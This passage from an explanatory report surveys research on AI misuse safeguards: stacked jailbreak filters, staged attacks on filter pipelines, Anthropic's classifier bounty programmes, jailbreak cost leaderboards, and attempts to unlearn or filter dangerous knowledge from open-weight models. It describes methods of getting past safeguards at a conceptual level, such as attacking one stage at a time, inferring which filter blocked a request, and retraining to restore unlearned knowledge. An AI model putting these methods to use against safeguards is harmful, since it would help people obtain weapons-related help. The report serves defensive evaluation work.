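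The safeguards were therefore far from independent, but most of the correlation between their failures arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose a fifth of attacks use easy requests, and each of two filters misses half of those attacks and none of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the two fail independently on each request, both miss a quarter of the attacks that use easy requests, or 5% of all attacks. That is five times the 1% expected from multiplying their overall miss rates, and the correlation is 0.44. In the Vicuna experiment, adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation between safeguards.

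Why two filters miss the same attacks matters to a company choosing its next filter, though it doesn't change how many attacks get through today. Replacing one filter with a different design should help if the two share a flaw in their training, but it won't help much if some requests are hard for every available design to catch.

### What the assembled stack added

The second test ran the same 800 attack prompts against all seven safeguards. Two safeguards blocked none, one blocked 7 and another blocked 30. Because these four blocked so few prompts, their failures overlapped almost completely.

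Multiplying the attack success rates measured for separate layers can make even useless layers look helpful, because it counts the model's own refusals once for each layer. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests against Vicuna alone, so it would also succeed on 74% against Vicuna with a layer that does nothing. Multiplying the rates for two such layers gives 55%, as if they had stopped a quarter of the successful attacks.

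Finally, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked whole combinations of layers. The table compares the results on Vicuna with a prediction that counts only the requests on which every layer in the combination had failed on its own.

| Combination | Predicted attack success | Measured | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both odd-text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and safety reminder | 67% | 76% | 73% |
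| Odd-token filter and character changes | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All except the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

No pair of layers did better than its stronger member. All six layers together beat the best single layer, but by less than predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between layers, but chance may explain much of it. Two attacks on the unprotected model, each succeeding 74% of the time with a correlation of 0.62, would both succeed on about 67% of requests. This matches the prediction for both pairs that include the middle-layer probe, so those predictions may be too low simply because an attack that fails once can succeed on another run.

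The seven-layer stack let through only 2% of attacks, but it also refused 83% of harmless requests. The guard model alone let through 3% and refused 26%. Adding the other six layers therefore reduced successful attacks by about one percentage point and increased refusals of harmless requests by 57 points. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but refused all 500 harmless requests.

Even the guard model's 3% depended on the attacker. A second program, which used a language model to rewrite the request, got past it 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. It is unclear how far these results apply to current commercial systems, since the models were small and old and most of the safeguards were weak. The experiment does show that the number of layers is a poor measure of a defence.

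### Two judges, or a judge and a rulebook

Layers of different kinds can do much better, at least when nobody is trying to evade them. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One layer was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were AI judges, which are general chat models asked whether the action was safe.

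Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

Yang converts such results into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent layers that would let through the same share. If P is the share that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, the number is

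n = ln P / ln g.

For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so adding the second judge was worth about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2.1, so the second layer counted as a full independent layer. When layers have unequal miss rates, n is somewhat above 1 even if the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses, so Yang reports this minimum value of n alongside each result.

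The pattern held across the main data. Under a strict count, which doesn't treat sending an action to a human as stopping it, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and pairs that combined rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were worth only 1.65. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, since a judge from OpenAI and one from DeepSeek were together worth about 1.3 layers.

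A layer's accuracy poorly predicted how much it improved the combined safeguards. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but did not improve any group of three judges, because the judges already caught the same actions. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions but still caught a few that groups of judges had missed.

The near-independence of rules and judges is less certain than it appears from the headline numbers. Yang found no correlation between them but couldn't rule out a moderate one. On a set of risky programs from another research team, where every layer missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs fell about halfway between independence and complete overlap. An independent layer can also be a weak one, as the basic rules were when they missed 53% of dangerous actions on cloud and similar systems they didn't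 cover.

The most important limit is that no attacker adapted to the safeguards. Fixed rules are easy to study, and someone who knows them can write an action that matches none of them. The combination that missed 1.3% would then depend entirely on its judge, which misses 10.5%, or more if the rewriting also fools it. Alotaibi and Ahmed saw the same weakness in one of their text filters, which blocked every prompt that ended in a computer-generated string of odd text but none of the fluent prompts.

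### Attacking one stage at a time

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker targets a pipeline of safeguards one stage at a time. Their pipeline combined a filter on requests, a model trained to refuse harmful ones, and a filter on answers. They favoured the defender by tuning the pipeline to refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than most companies would accept. On a set of clearly dangerous requests, the strongest of three ordinary jailbreaking methods never succeeded.

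McKenzie and colleagues then worked out how to get past each stage in turn and combined the methods, which raised the attack success rate from zero to 71%. A test using only ordinary attacks would have found no way through the pipeline. The filters still had some value, since the combined attack did worse than an ordinary jailbreak would have done against the model alone.

The staged attack relied on knowing which stage had blocked each attempt. As the earlier calculation showed, two filters take far fewer attempts to beat if the attacker can work on them separately. In 2025, the service for Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. They also suggest running every stage even after one has blocked a request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which one it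 was.

Hiding which stage blocked a request would prevent this form of the attack but not every form. McKenzie and colleagues also prepared the attack on a substitute pipeline they controlled, then used it on the target, where it succeeded 33% of the time. The target would have seen only 40 attempts per request, so its monitors would have had much less evidence of an attack. An attacker with no inside access might succeed less often, because the researchers picked their best candidates by testing them on the target's separate parts. They also expected this version to fail against a filter that checks an answer while the model is still writing it. Hiding the stage works best if the filters are private and unlike anything the attacker can download.

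### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's filters

The most thoroughly tested commercial safeguards are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

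After an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When Sharma and colleagues required roughly the full detail, nobody got more than six. One report had looked like a complete success, but an error in the code around the filter had released a little more text after the filter had signaled the system to stop.

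The early version was too strict for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical one, which increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new filters, compared with 14% without filters. The 3,000 hours of human testing covered only the early version.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported new weaknesses in the earlier design. Some attacks scattered a request through harmless material, and others disguised the answer so that a filter checking it alone would not flag it. Their main remedy was a filter that checks the request and the answer together. To save compute, they then added a lightweight first stage, which they later replaced with a probe on the model's internal activity.

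Participants now had eight questions. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the unprotected model's detail, and as universal if it did so for all eight.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Universal jailbreaks found | Share of traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
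| Request and answer read together | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| With a cheap first stage | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in cost is the clearest improvement. The final version also refused only one query in 2,000. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic it wrongly refused must be even lower.

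The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but there would still be roughly a 12% chance of no more than one. The 1,736 hours that people spent on the final version are better evidence about universal jailbreaks. If participants find these at a constant rate, the average time to find one is unlikely to be less than about 580 hours, since they went 1,736 hours without finding any.

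That estimate applies only to people like the bounty participants. They also found no universal jailbreak in the version whose first stage uses little compute, but expert testers outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants can therefore miss a jailbreak that better-equipped attackers can find.

The final version also gives evidence on whether layers fail together. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores that different filters gave to about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. The probe and a separate filter model agreed less than two filter models did, and combining the probe with the filter model stopped more attacks. This fits Yang's finding that a different kind of check adds more than another of the same kind. The probes in the Vicuna experiment, by contrast, stopped none of the attacks that had adapted to them. Anthropic's probe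 is more sophisticated, but the recorded attacks hadn't adapted to it, so the later human testing is the more demanding test.

An added stage doesn't always count as another layer under the multiplication rule. In Anthropic's final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the larger filter. An attack that the probe doesn't flag never reaches the filter, so an attacker can win by getting past the probe alone. The designers therefore have to set the probe to flag anything even slightly suspicious. They can do this because sending a harmless user's traffic to the filter has no downside for the user.

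### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its experts need to break them. For certain kinds of harmful request, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in this time between two models released six months apart. It also says AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

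In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on AISI's attacks, said the first model took about ten minutes to break and the second over seven hours. The ten minutes don't include inventing the attack, because the team used a public one it already knew. Part of the 40-fold increase therefore reflects the difference between reusing an attack and finding a new one. The increase is still progress, since many attackers can only copy what others have published. But if someone publishes the seven-hour attack, others may be able to repeat it in minutes until the company repairs the flaw.

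Davies attributes the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, because more capable models had been only slightly harder to break. One model took about five hours to break for a narrow set of biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. Across different companies' latest models, the time ranged from about half an hour to five hours. These are rough figures from a few cases, but they explain how a company can report strong safeguards while people online show its model producing harmful output.

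Seven hours is a serious obstacle to someone acting on impulse but a very small one to an organised group. Davies expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve, and thinks the field is far from stopping dedicated adversaries.

An attack can also make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two ways of disguising requests and answers on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A person following dangerous instructions from the weakened model would have trouble knowing which parts were wrong. This protection is unreliable, though, because the loss varies between attacks and more recent research suggests that it disappears in more capable models.

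### What $58 buys

In July 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, put prices on jailbreaks. The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The researchers called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

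| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; estimated above $14,000 |

Against Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations worked universally, compared with about 6% of the random ones, so someone with that experience would probably succeed on the first try. The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found.

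The $58 is simply FAR.AI's spending on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. In total, the search cost about $3,700 for Grok. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the expected cost of finding one and confirming that it is reliable. That cost is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried × attempts per combination.

To save money, the imagined attacker first tries each combination on 8 of the 103 test requests and continues to the other 95 only if at least half of the 8 work. Suppose one combination in 50 is universal, a tenth pass the short test, and each attempt costs five cents. The average combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts, so finding a universal one takes about 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts and costs $44. Without the short test, it would cost about $258.

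The cost model also corrects for near-duplicates. Ten versions of one jailbreak expose an AI model less than ten unrelated jailbreaks, so the estimated cost rises when the successful combinations are similar.

The two methods can rank risks differently. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports an average cost of $24 for Grok in cyber, its cheapest area. But the estimated cost of finding just one reliable jailbreak in cyber is $206, the highest of the four areas in which random search broke Grok. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

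The $14,000 figure is a lower limit and depends as much on the size of the test as on the models. When a test finds no successes, a standard rule gives 95% confidence that the expected number of successes in a test of that size is below about three. The more combinations the testers try without success, the higher the minimum cost they can claim. Timm and colleagues give the same limit for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found nothing. The figure can't show whether Claude or GPT is harder to break, or whether breaking either would cost $15,000 or $15 million.

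### What the price leaves out

Some omissions make jailbreaks look too cheap. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and collection of techniques, and leave out the cost of building them. They also leave out the cost of accounts lost to bans, though a few thousand harmful requests might well attract attention. Timm and colleagues checked whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct or would help someone build a weapon.

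Other omissions make attacks look more expensive than they are. FAR.AI's automatic scoring missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample. More importantly, the test excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers, because the researchers considered them too expensive to run on this scale. Adaptive attacks had broken most of the prompt-injection defences in earlier experiments.

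One such method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking (February 2026), needed hundreds of thousands of queries and raised many flags.

Skilled testers also get further than fixed attacks do. AISI found jailbreaks in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, and one of the two models that FAR.AI did not break belongs to that family. These results are compatible because a model that resists 1,500 ready-made combinations can still fall to people who study it. FAR.AI calls the safeguards of the two strongest models imperfect, though much better than those of their predecessors.

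The dollar figures are most useful for comparing models. They show that a moderately careful amateur would have found Grok and Gemini far easier to misuse than Claude or GPT in July 2026, but they don't measure what a state or a well-funded criminal group would have to pay.

### The attacker who goes elsewhere

An attacker who wants dangerous information doesn't usually care which company provides it, so if one model refuses, the attacker can try another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* concludes that the security of the whole system depends greatly on the weakest advanced model attackers can access.

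As with a safe that has several ways in, blocking the cheapest route sends the attacker to the next cheapest. By FAR.AI's averages, making Claude ten times harder to jailbreak would leave the cheapest attack at $58, the cost of jailbreaking Grok. Bringing Grok up to Claude's level would raise the minimum to $278, the cost for Gemini. The cheapest attack on these four models would cost more than $14,000 only if both Grok and Gemini improved.

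Switching can also weaken bans. An attacker who loses an account with one company can start again with another, much as someone with several accounts that a company can't link can carry on after losing one. Unless companies share what they know about attackers, each sees only part of the search.

But the model with the weakest safeguards determines how much effort an attacker needs only if it is good enough for the attacker's purpose. If the best-protected model is the only one capable of a task, its safeguards still matter a great deal. FAR.AI measured how easily models gave harmful answers, not how much each model would help a real project, so its ranking doesn't show how often this is the case.

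Which model is weakest also depends on the subject. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that were easily jailbroken in other subjects. Ten of the expert's combinations had worked in biology on an earlier version of Grok, but none worked on Grok 4.5. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon would therefore have gained much less by switching between these models than someone planning a cyberattack.

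In response, FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that would require every developer to resist common jailbreaks using defences that competitors already run. This resembles the required standard of care in Varian's model of the city wall. The standard looks achievable, since two companies' models withstood every attack in FAR.AI's test and filters like Anthropic's now cost little to run. It would help much less with open-weight models, because their users can remove the filters.

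## Experiments on removing knowledge from models whose weights are public

An open-weight model is the hardest case for the defender because attackers work unseen on their own copies, which the developer can't repair. In the earlier formula p/(p + q), the chance q that an attempt leads to a ban is zero, so any attack with some chance of working eventually works. The defender's only protection is the resources the attack requires.

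As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, the developer of an open model can't control who has access to it or what goes in and out. Any safeguard therefore has to be in the weights. Developers can train a model to refuse requests, but an attacker can undo this with a few steps of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to fit a small batch of text. Unlearning is more ambitious because it is meant to remove the knowledge itself, leaving the attacker nothing to recover.

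Unlearning is easier to protect in a model that a company serves only through its own interface, where rate limits, filters and bans still apply. Some companies let customers retrain a hosted model on their own data, which can bring back the unwanted knowledge, but the company still holds the weights and can respond. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) presents a method whose effect doesn't survive full retraining, but the company can preserve the unlearning by reapplying the same change to the weights once the customer has finished. It couldn't do that to a downloaded or stolen copy.

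### How unlearning works

Most methods start from a finished model and two collections of text. The forget set covers the unwanted subject, and the retain set covers things the model should still know. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word. Unlearning tries to keep the loss low on the retain set while spoiling the model's performance on the forget set. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested three common ways of doing this:

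- Gradient difference trains directly against the unwanted knowledge. It minimises L(retain) − L(forget), where L is the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting the forget set.
- Maximum entropy trains the model to treat every possible next word as equally likely when it reads text from the forget set.
- Representation misdirection, or RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity. When the model reads forget-set text, RMU pushes the activity in certain layers in a random direction. For other text, it keeps the activity close to what it was before.

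Researchers usually measure the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover specialist knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks but are not dangerous themselves. Each has four possible answers, so a model without this knowledge should score about 25% by guessing.

### Hidden or removed?

A low score can mean that the knowledge has gone or that the model no longer shows it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference with an example. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine a world in which it was founded in 1949 and someone trained the same model there. If unlearning has truly removed the date, the weights afterwards should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

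I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still depend on the answer, the fact is only hidden.

An early test examined a version of Llama 2 that had supposedly unlearned Harry Potter. On its creators' measure of familiarity, which scored how well it continued passages about Harry Potter, it scored 77% lower than the original model. But *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that it answered short trivia questions slightly better than the original. Retraining it on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the text of the books, also brought its familiarity score close to the original's. The trivia result is more convincing, because retraining on a tenth of the books may have taught the model about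 Harry Potter again.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) largely avoided this problem by retraining on very little text, some of it unrelated to the questions. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with DPO, which they used to train the model to refuse questions on the same subjects. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

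| Safeguard | Before retraining | After 5 examples from the forget set | After 10 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – | – |
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Ten harmless examples can't teach a model specialist virology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the model. The model trained with RMU, then a leading unlearning method, recovered more of its accuracy than the model with ordinary refusal training. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's accuracy to 64.7% by suppressing certain patterns in its internal activity, without changing its weights. An attacker may not need text on the right subject, since attacks that targeted biology in *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) also restored knowledge of cybersecurity.

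Deeb and Roger designed a more careful test. They divided facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing some facts would not help in guessing the rest, such as the dates of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all five groups, then retrained the model on four of them (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth (157 questions). Any improvement on the fifth group had to come from knowledge still in the model.

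For facts the model had learned in its original training, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method tested. The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would score 25%, which would count as 42% recovery. An 88% recovery would mean a score of about 53%, so the model would have regained about four-fifths of its original advantage over guessing.

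The results were very different for invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model shortly before unlearning them. With two of the three methods, recovery stayed below 35%, and guessing alone would give at least 25%. Researchers who test unlearning on facts they have just added may therefore get misleadingly good results. Passing the test also wouldn't prove that the facts were removed, because a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that uncovering some would not uncover the others.

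Lee and colleagues showed most clearly that you can't tell from a model's answers whether knowledge has been removed. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs were nearly identical, including on Korean text. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

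Actually removing knowledge isn't enough to make a model secure, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs examples in which the weights contain no information about the answers, but the model can learn them in one step of retraining. An attacker who has the right data cares how fast the model learns, and Deeb and Roger's definition doesn't cover that.

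Fast recovery can also be misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found on several models that the unlearning methods that looked best before retraining let the most knowledge return afterwards. In one case, however, unlearning had badly damaged the whole model, and retraining raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so part of what looked like recovered knowledge was a recovery of general ability.

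### Training a model to resist retraining

If retraining brings the knowledge back, a developer can try to make retraining fail. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR that rehearses the attack. It first applies an ordinary safeguard and then repeats three steps 750 times:

1. Simulate attackers who retrain the current model for 64 steps.
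2. Measure how much of the unwanted ability the attacked copies have recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attacks would recover less, while keeping its other abilities close to what they were.

Tamirisa and colleagues then ran up to 26 different attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, average accuracy on the biology questions was 35.2% with TAR, compared with 61% to 66% for the other safeguards and 70.5% for a model with no safeguard. TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That would put off many developers, since users can easily choose a different open model.

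An average across attacks is also the wrong measure here, because the attacker needs only one that works. If 25 attacks left accuracy at 25% and one restored it to 70%, the average would be under 27%. TAR was indeed less reliable against attacks that retrained only a small set of added weights, and against attacks that used certain learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights.

Later the same year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), by Qi, Wei and colleagues, retested TAR and a similar method, RepNoise. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote this paper and, later, *The Attacker Moves Second*. According to *A Few Steps Further* (2026), the retest found that repeating an attack with different random seeds, or changing the learning-rate schedule, the wording of the prompts or the retraining data, could be enough to overturn the original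 conclusions. An attacker might well vary these ordinary choices after a failed run.

Newer defences can also be defeated. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Some slowed relearning at low learning rates, but none prevented it once the testers tried enough rates. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simpler methods can also defeat safeguards designed to resist retraining. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still described the best unlearning algorithms as consistently failing within dozens of training steps.

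Some of the more hopeful results come from very weak attacks. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a new defence had an unlearning score of 0.64 after retraining, compared with 0.37 for the standard method (higher scores mean that less knowledge has returned). This is a real improvement, but the attack used only 60 examples. As *A Few Steps Further* emphasises, the attacker alone decides how long to retrain, so a test that stops early mostly shows that the defence slows the attacker down.

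### Starting again without the knowledge

In the Korean experiment, the models that learned slowly all had weights that had never encoded Korean. Developers can get closer to this by training a new model to imitate one that has been through unlearning, a process called distillation. Lee and colleagues found that the new model acquires the visible behaviour without most of the hidden ability.

Distilling into a completely fresh model costs almost as much as training one. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the old weights and then repairing them by distillation. The damaged weights are

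(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ is the weights after unlearning, N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the model starts from scratch. More damage makes relearning slower but makes the repair more expensive.

At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Those results come from small models on artificial tasks, such as unlearning Korean or multiplication. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter model, the method slowed relearning but lowered a general test score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data. That is plausible,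 but testing it would require a longer repair.

The more direct approach is never to teach the model the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) showed that a fairly crude filter can do this, although developers had long considered it impractical to find the dangerous documents among hundreds of millions. The filter first flags any document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. The stricter version discards every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the total. In the other version, a small language model rechecks the flagged documents from the last stage of training and restores the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

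O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They dropped questions from the WMDP benchmark that a model could answer from patterns in the answer options, because they had found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology test. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on biological threats than one trained on unfiltered data, with no visible loss in unrelated abilities.

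The filtered models' dangerous knowledge stayed low through 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much retraining as the older safeguards had withstood. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects. The test covered only a few retraining set-ups, so a better attack might have restored more of the knowledge.

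Filtering seems to work for knowledge but much less well for attitudes. Models trained without toxic text, for example, aren't consistently harder to make toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise facts to help with virology but can learn to be abusive from almost any text. They also added false documents about biological threats to the training data, but this did not improve on filtering alone. It often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents familiarised them with the subject.

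### The best result of 2026

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with unlearning during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and discarded the most medical fifth of the training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the discarded documents.

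They measured resistance by counting how many tokens of medical research text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER | DETER compared with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
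| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

General performance hardly changed, but the models became noticeably worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine. The growing advantage is encouraging because developers mainly want to protect much larger models. RMU, which is applied after training, shows no such growth.

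The protection is tiny in absolute terms. Retraining the largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^16 operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. One modern data-centre chip can do that in under a minute. The attack takes 0.010% of the compute used to train the model originally, compared with about 0.017% for the smallest model, so the attack's share of training compute was no higher for the largest model.

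These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering alone resisted 305 million tokens of retraining. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, it failed after 100,000. The different measures probably explain much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi scored how well a model predicts medical prose, which a model can quickly improve at by picking up the style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions, which require knowing the facts. The subjects and model sizes also differed. When Glarou and Jaggi used medical questions as well, their largest model still did worse than one with filtering alone at the end of a much longer attack, equal to 0.08% of the original training. So the "20 times" result is good evidence of how the methods rank, but a poor guide to how long a dangerous skill would stay out of reach.

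### What the attacker would have to pay

The attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, it would cost $102. The original training used about 1,800 times as many tokens as the attack. At the same speed, training such a model from scratch would take about 61,000 chip-hours and cost $184,000, although a well-organised training run would be more efficient.

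| Route to a model with the knowledge | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Retrain the filtered model as O'Brien and colleagues did | $102, but it failed |
| Retrain it for 100 times as long, if that is enough | $10,200 |
| Train a similar model from scratch | about $184,000 |
| Download a similar unfiltered model | close to nothing |

Tamirisa and colleagues excluded attackers who can spend a significant share of the original training cost, because they could train their own model. That is reasonable, but it leaves a wide range of budgets that would cover retraining but not training from scratch. The range is wider for larger models. If a developer trains on 15 trillion tokens, a 305-million-token attack uses about 1/49,000 as much text.

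However, the attacker's main expense may be data rather than computing power. Retraining needs good text on the dangerous subject, which O'Brien and colleagues expect to be the bottleneck. WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on its questions and texts, so a smaller collection might still cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. If the data costs $50,000, retraining for 100 times as long comes to about $60,000 in total. This expense protects a filtered model much better than one whose knowledge is only hidden, since ten harmless examples were enough to undo RMU. But once one group has paid, it can share the data or the restored model with others.

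The skills involved are also getting easier to obtain. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once an AI model can do the engineering, resistance to tampering is largely a question of how much the attack costs. An AI assistant could plausibly run the search over learning rates and datasets that defeated earlier defences. It would help less with finding unpublished expert material.

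The last row of the table often matters most. O'Brien and colleagues published their unfiltered model alongside the filtered ones so that other researchers could compare them. Both kinds are weaker than other open models of similar size, so anyone who wanted the missing knowledge would download one of those instead. As with hosted models, a safeguard on one open model does little unless that model is clearly more capable than every unprotected one or all the leading developers filter the same subjects.

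### Knowledge from the prompt or a search

Even after the knowledge is completely removed, a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on scientific abstracts. The filtered models did badly without the abstracts but did well, much like the unfiltered model, when the prompt included the right one. An attacker who can supply the papers, or connect the model to a search tool, can therefore get around the filtering without retraining.

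How much this helps an attacker depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone with a search tool could look up the same information without the model. That point is stronger for a single fact than for a project that requires combining dozens of papers and correcting mistakes in the laboratory. A capable model might help with such a project even if it had not been trained on the subject. The experiment can't show how large that benefit would be, because it used fairly weak models and questions whose answers could be found in a paper's abstract.

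Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts. The two methods protect against different attacks, since filtering resists retraining and circuit breaking interferes with reading dangerous material in the prompt. But retraining easily removes circuit breaking. When O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including the combination.

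With a hosted model, the same ability to read could help the defender. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a separate library open only to trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The company could then withdraw access from anyone who misused it. It would not have this control over a downloaded model, because the user decides what that model reads.

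## Experiments on removing and forging watermarks

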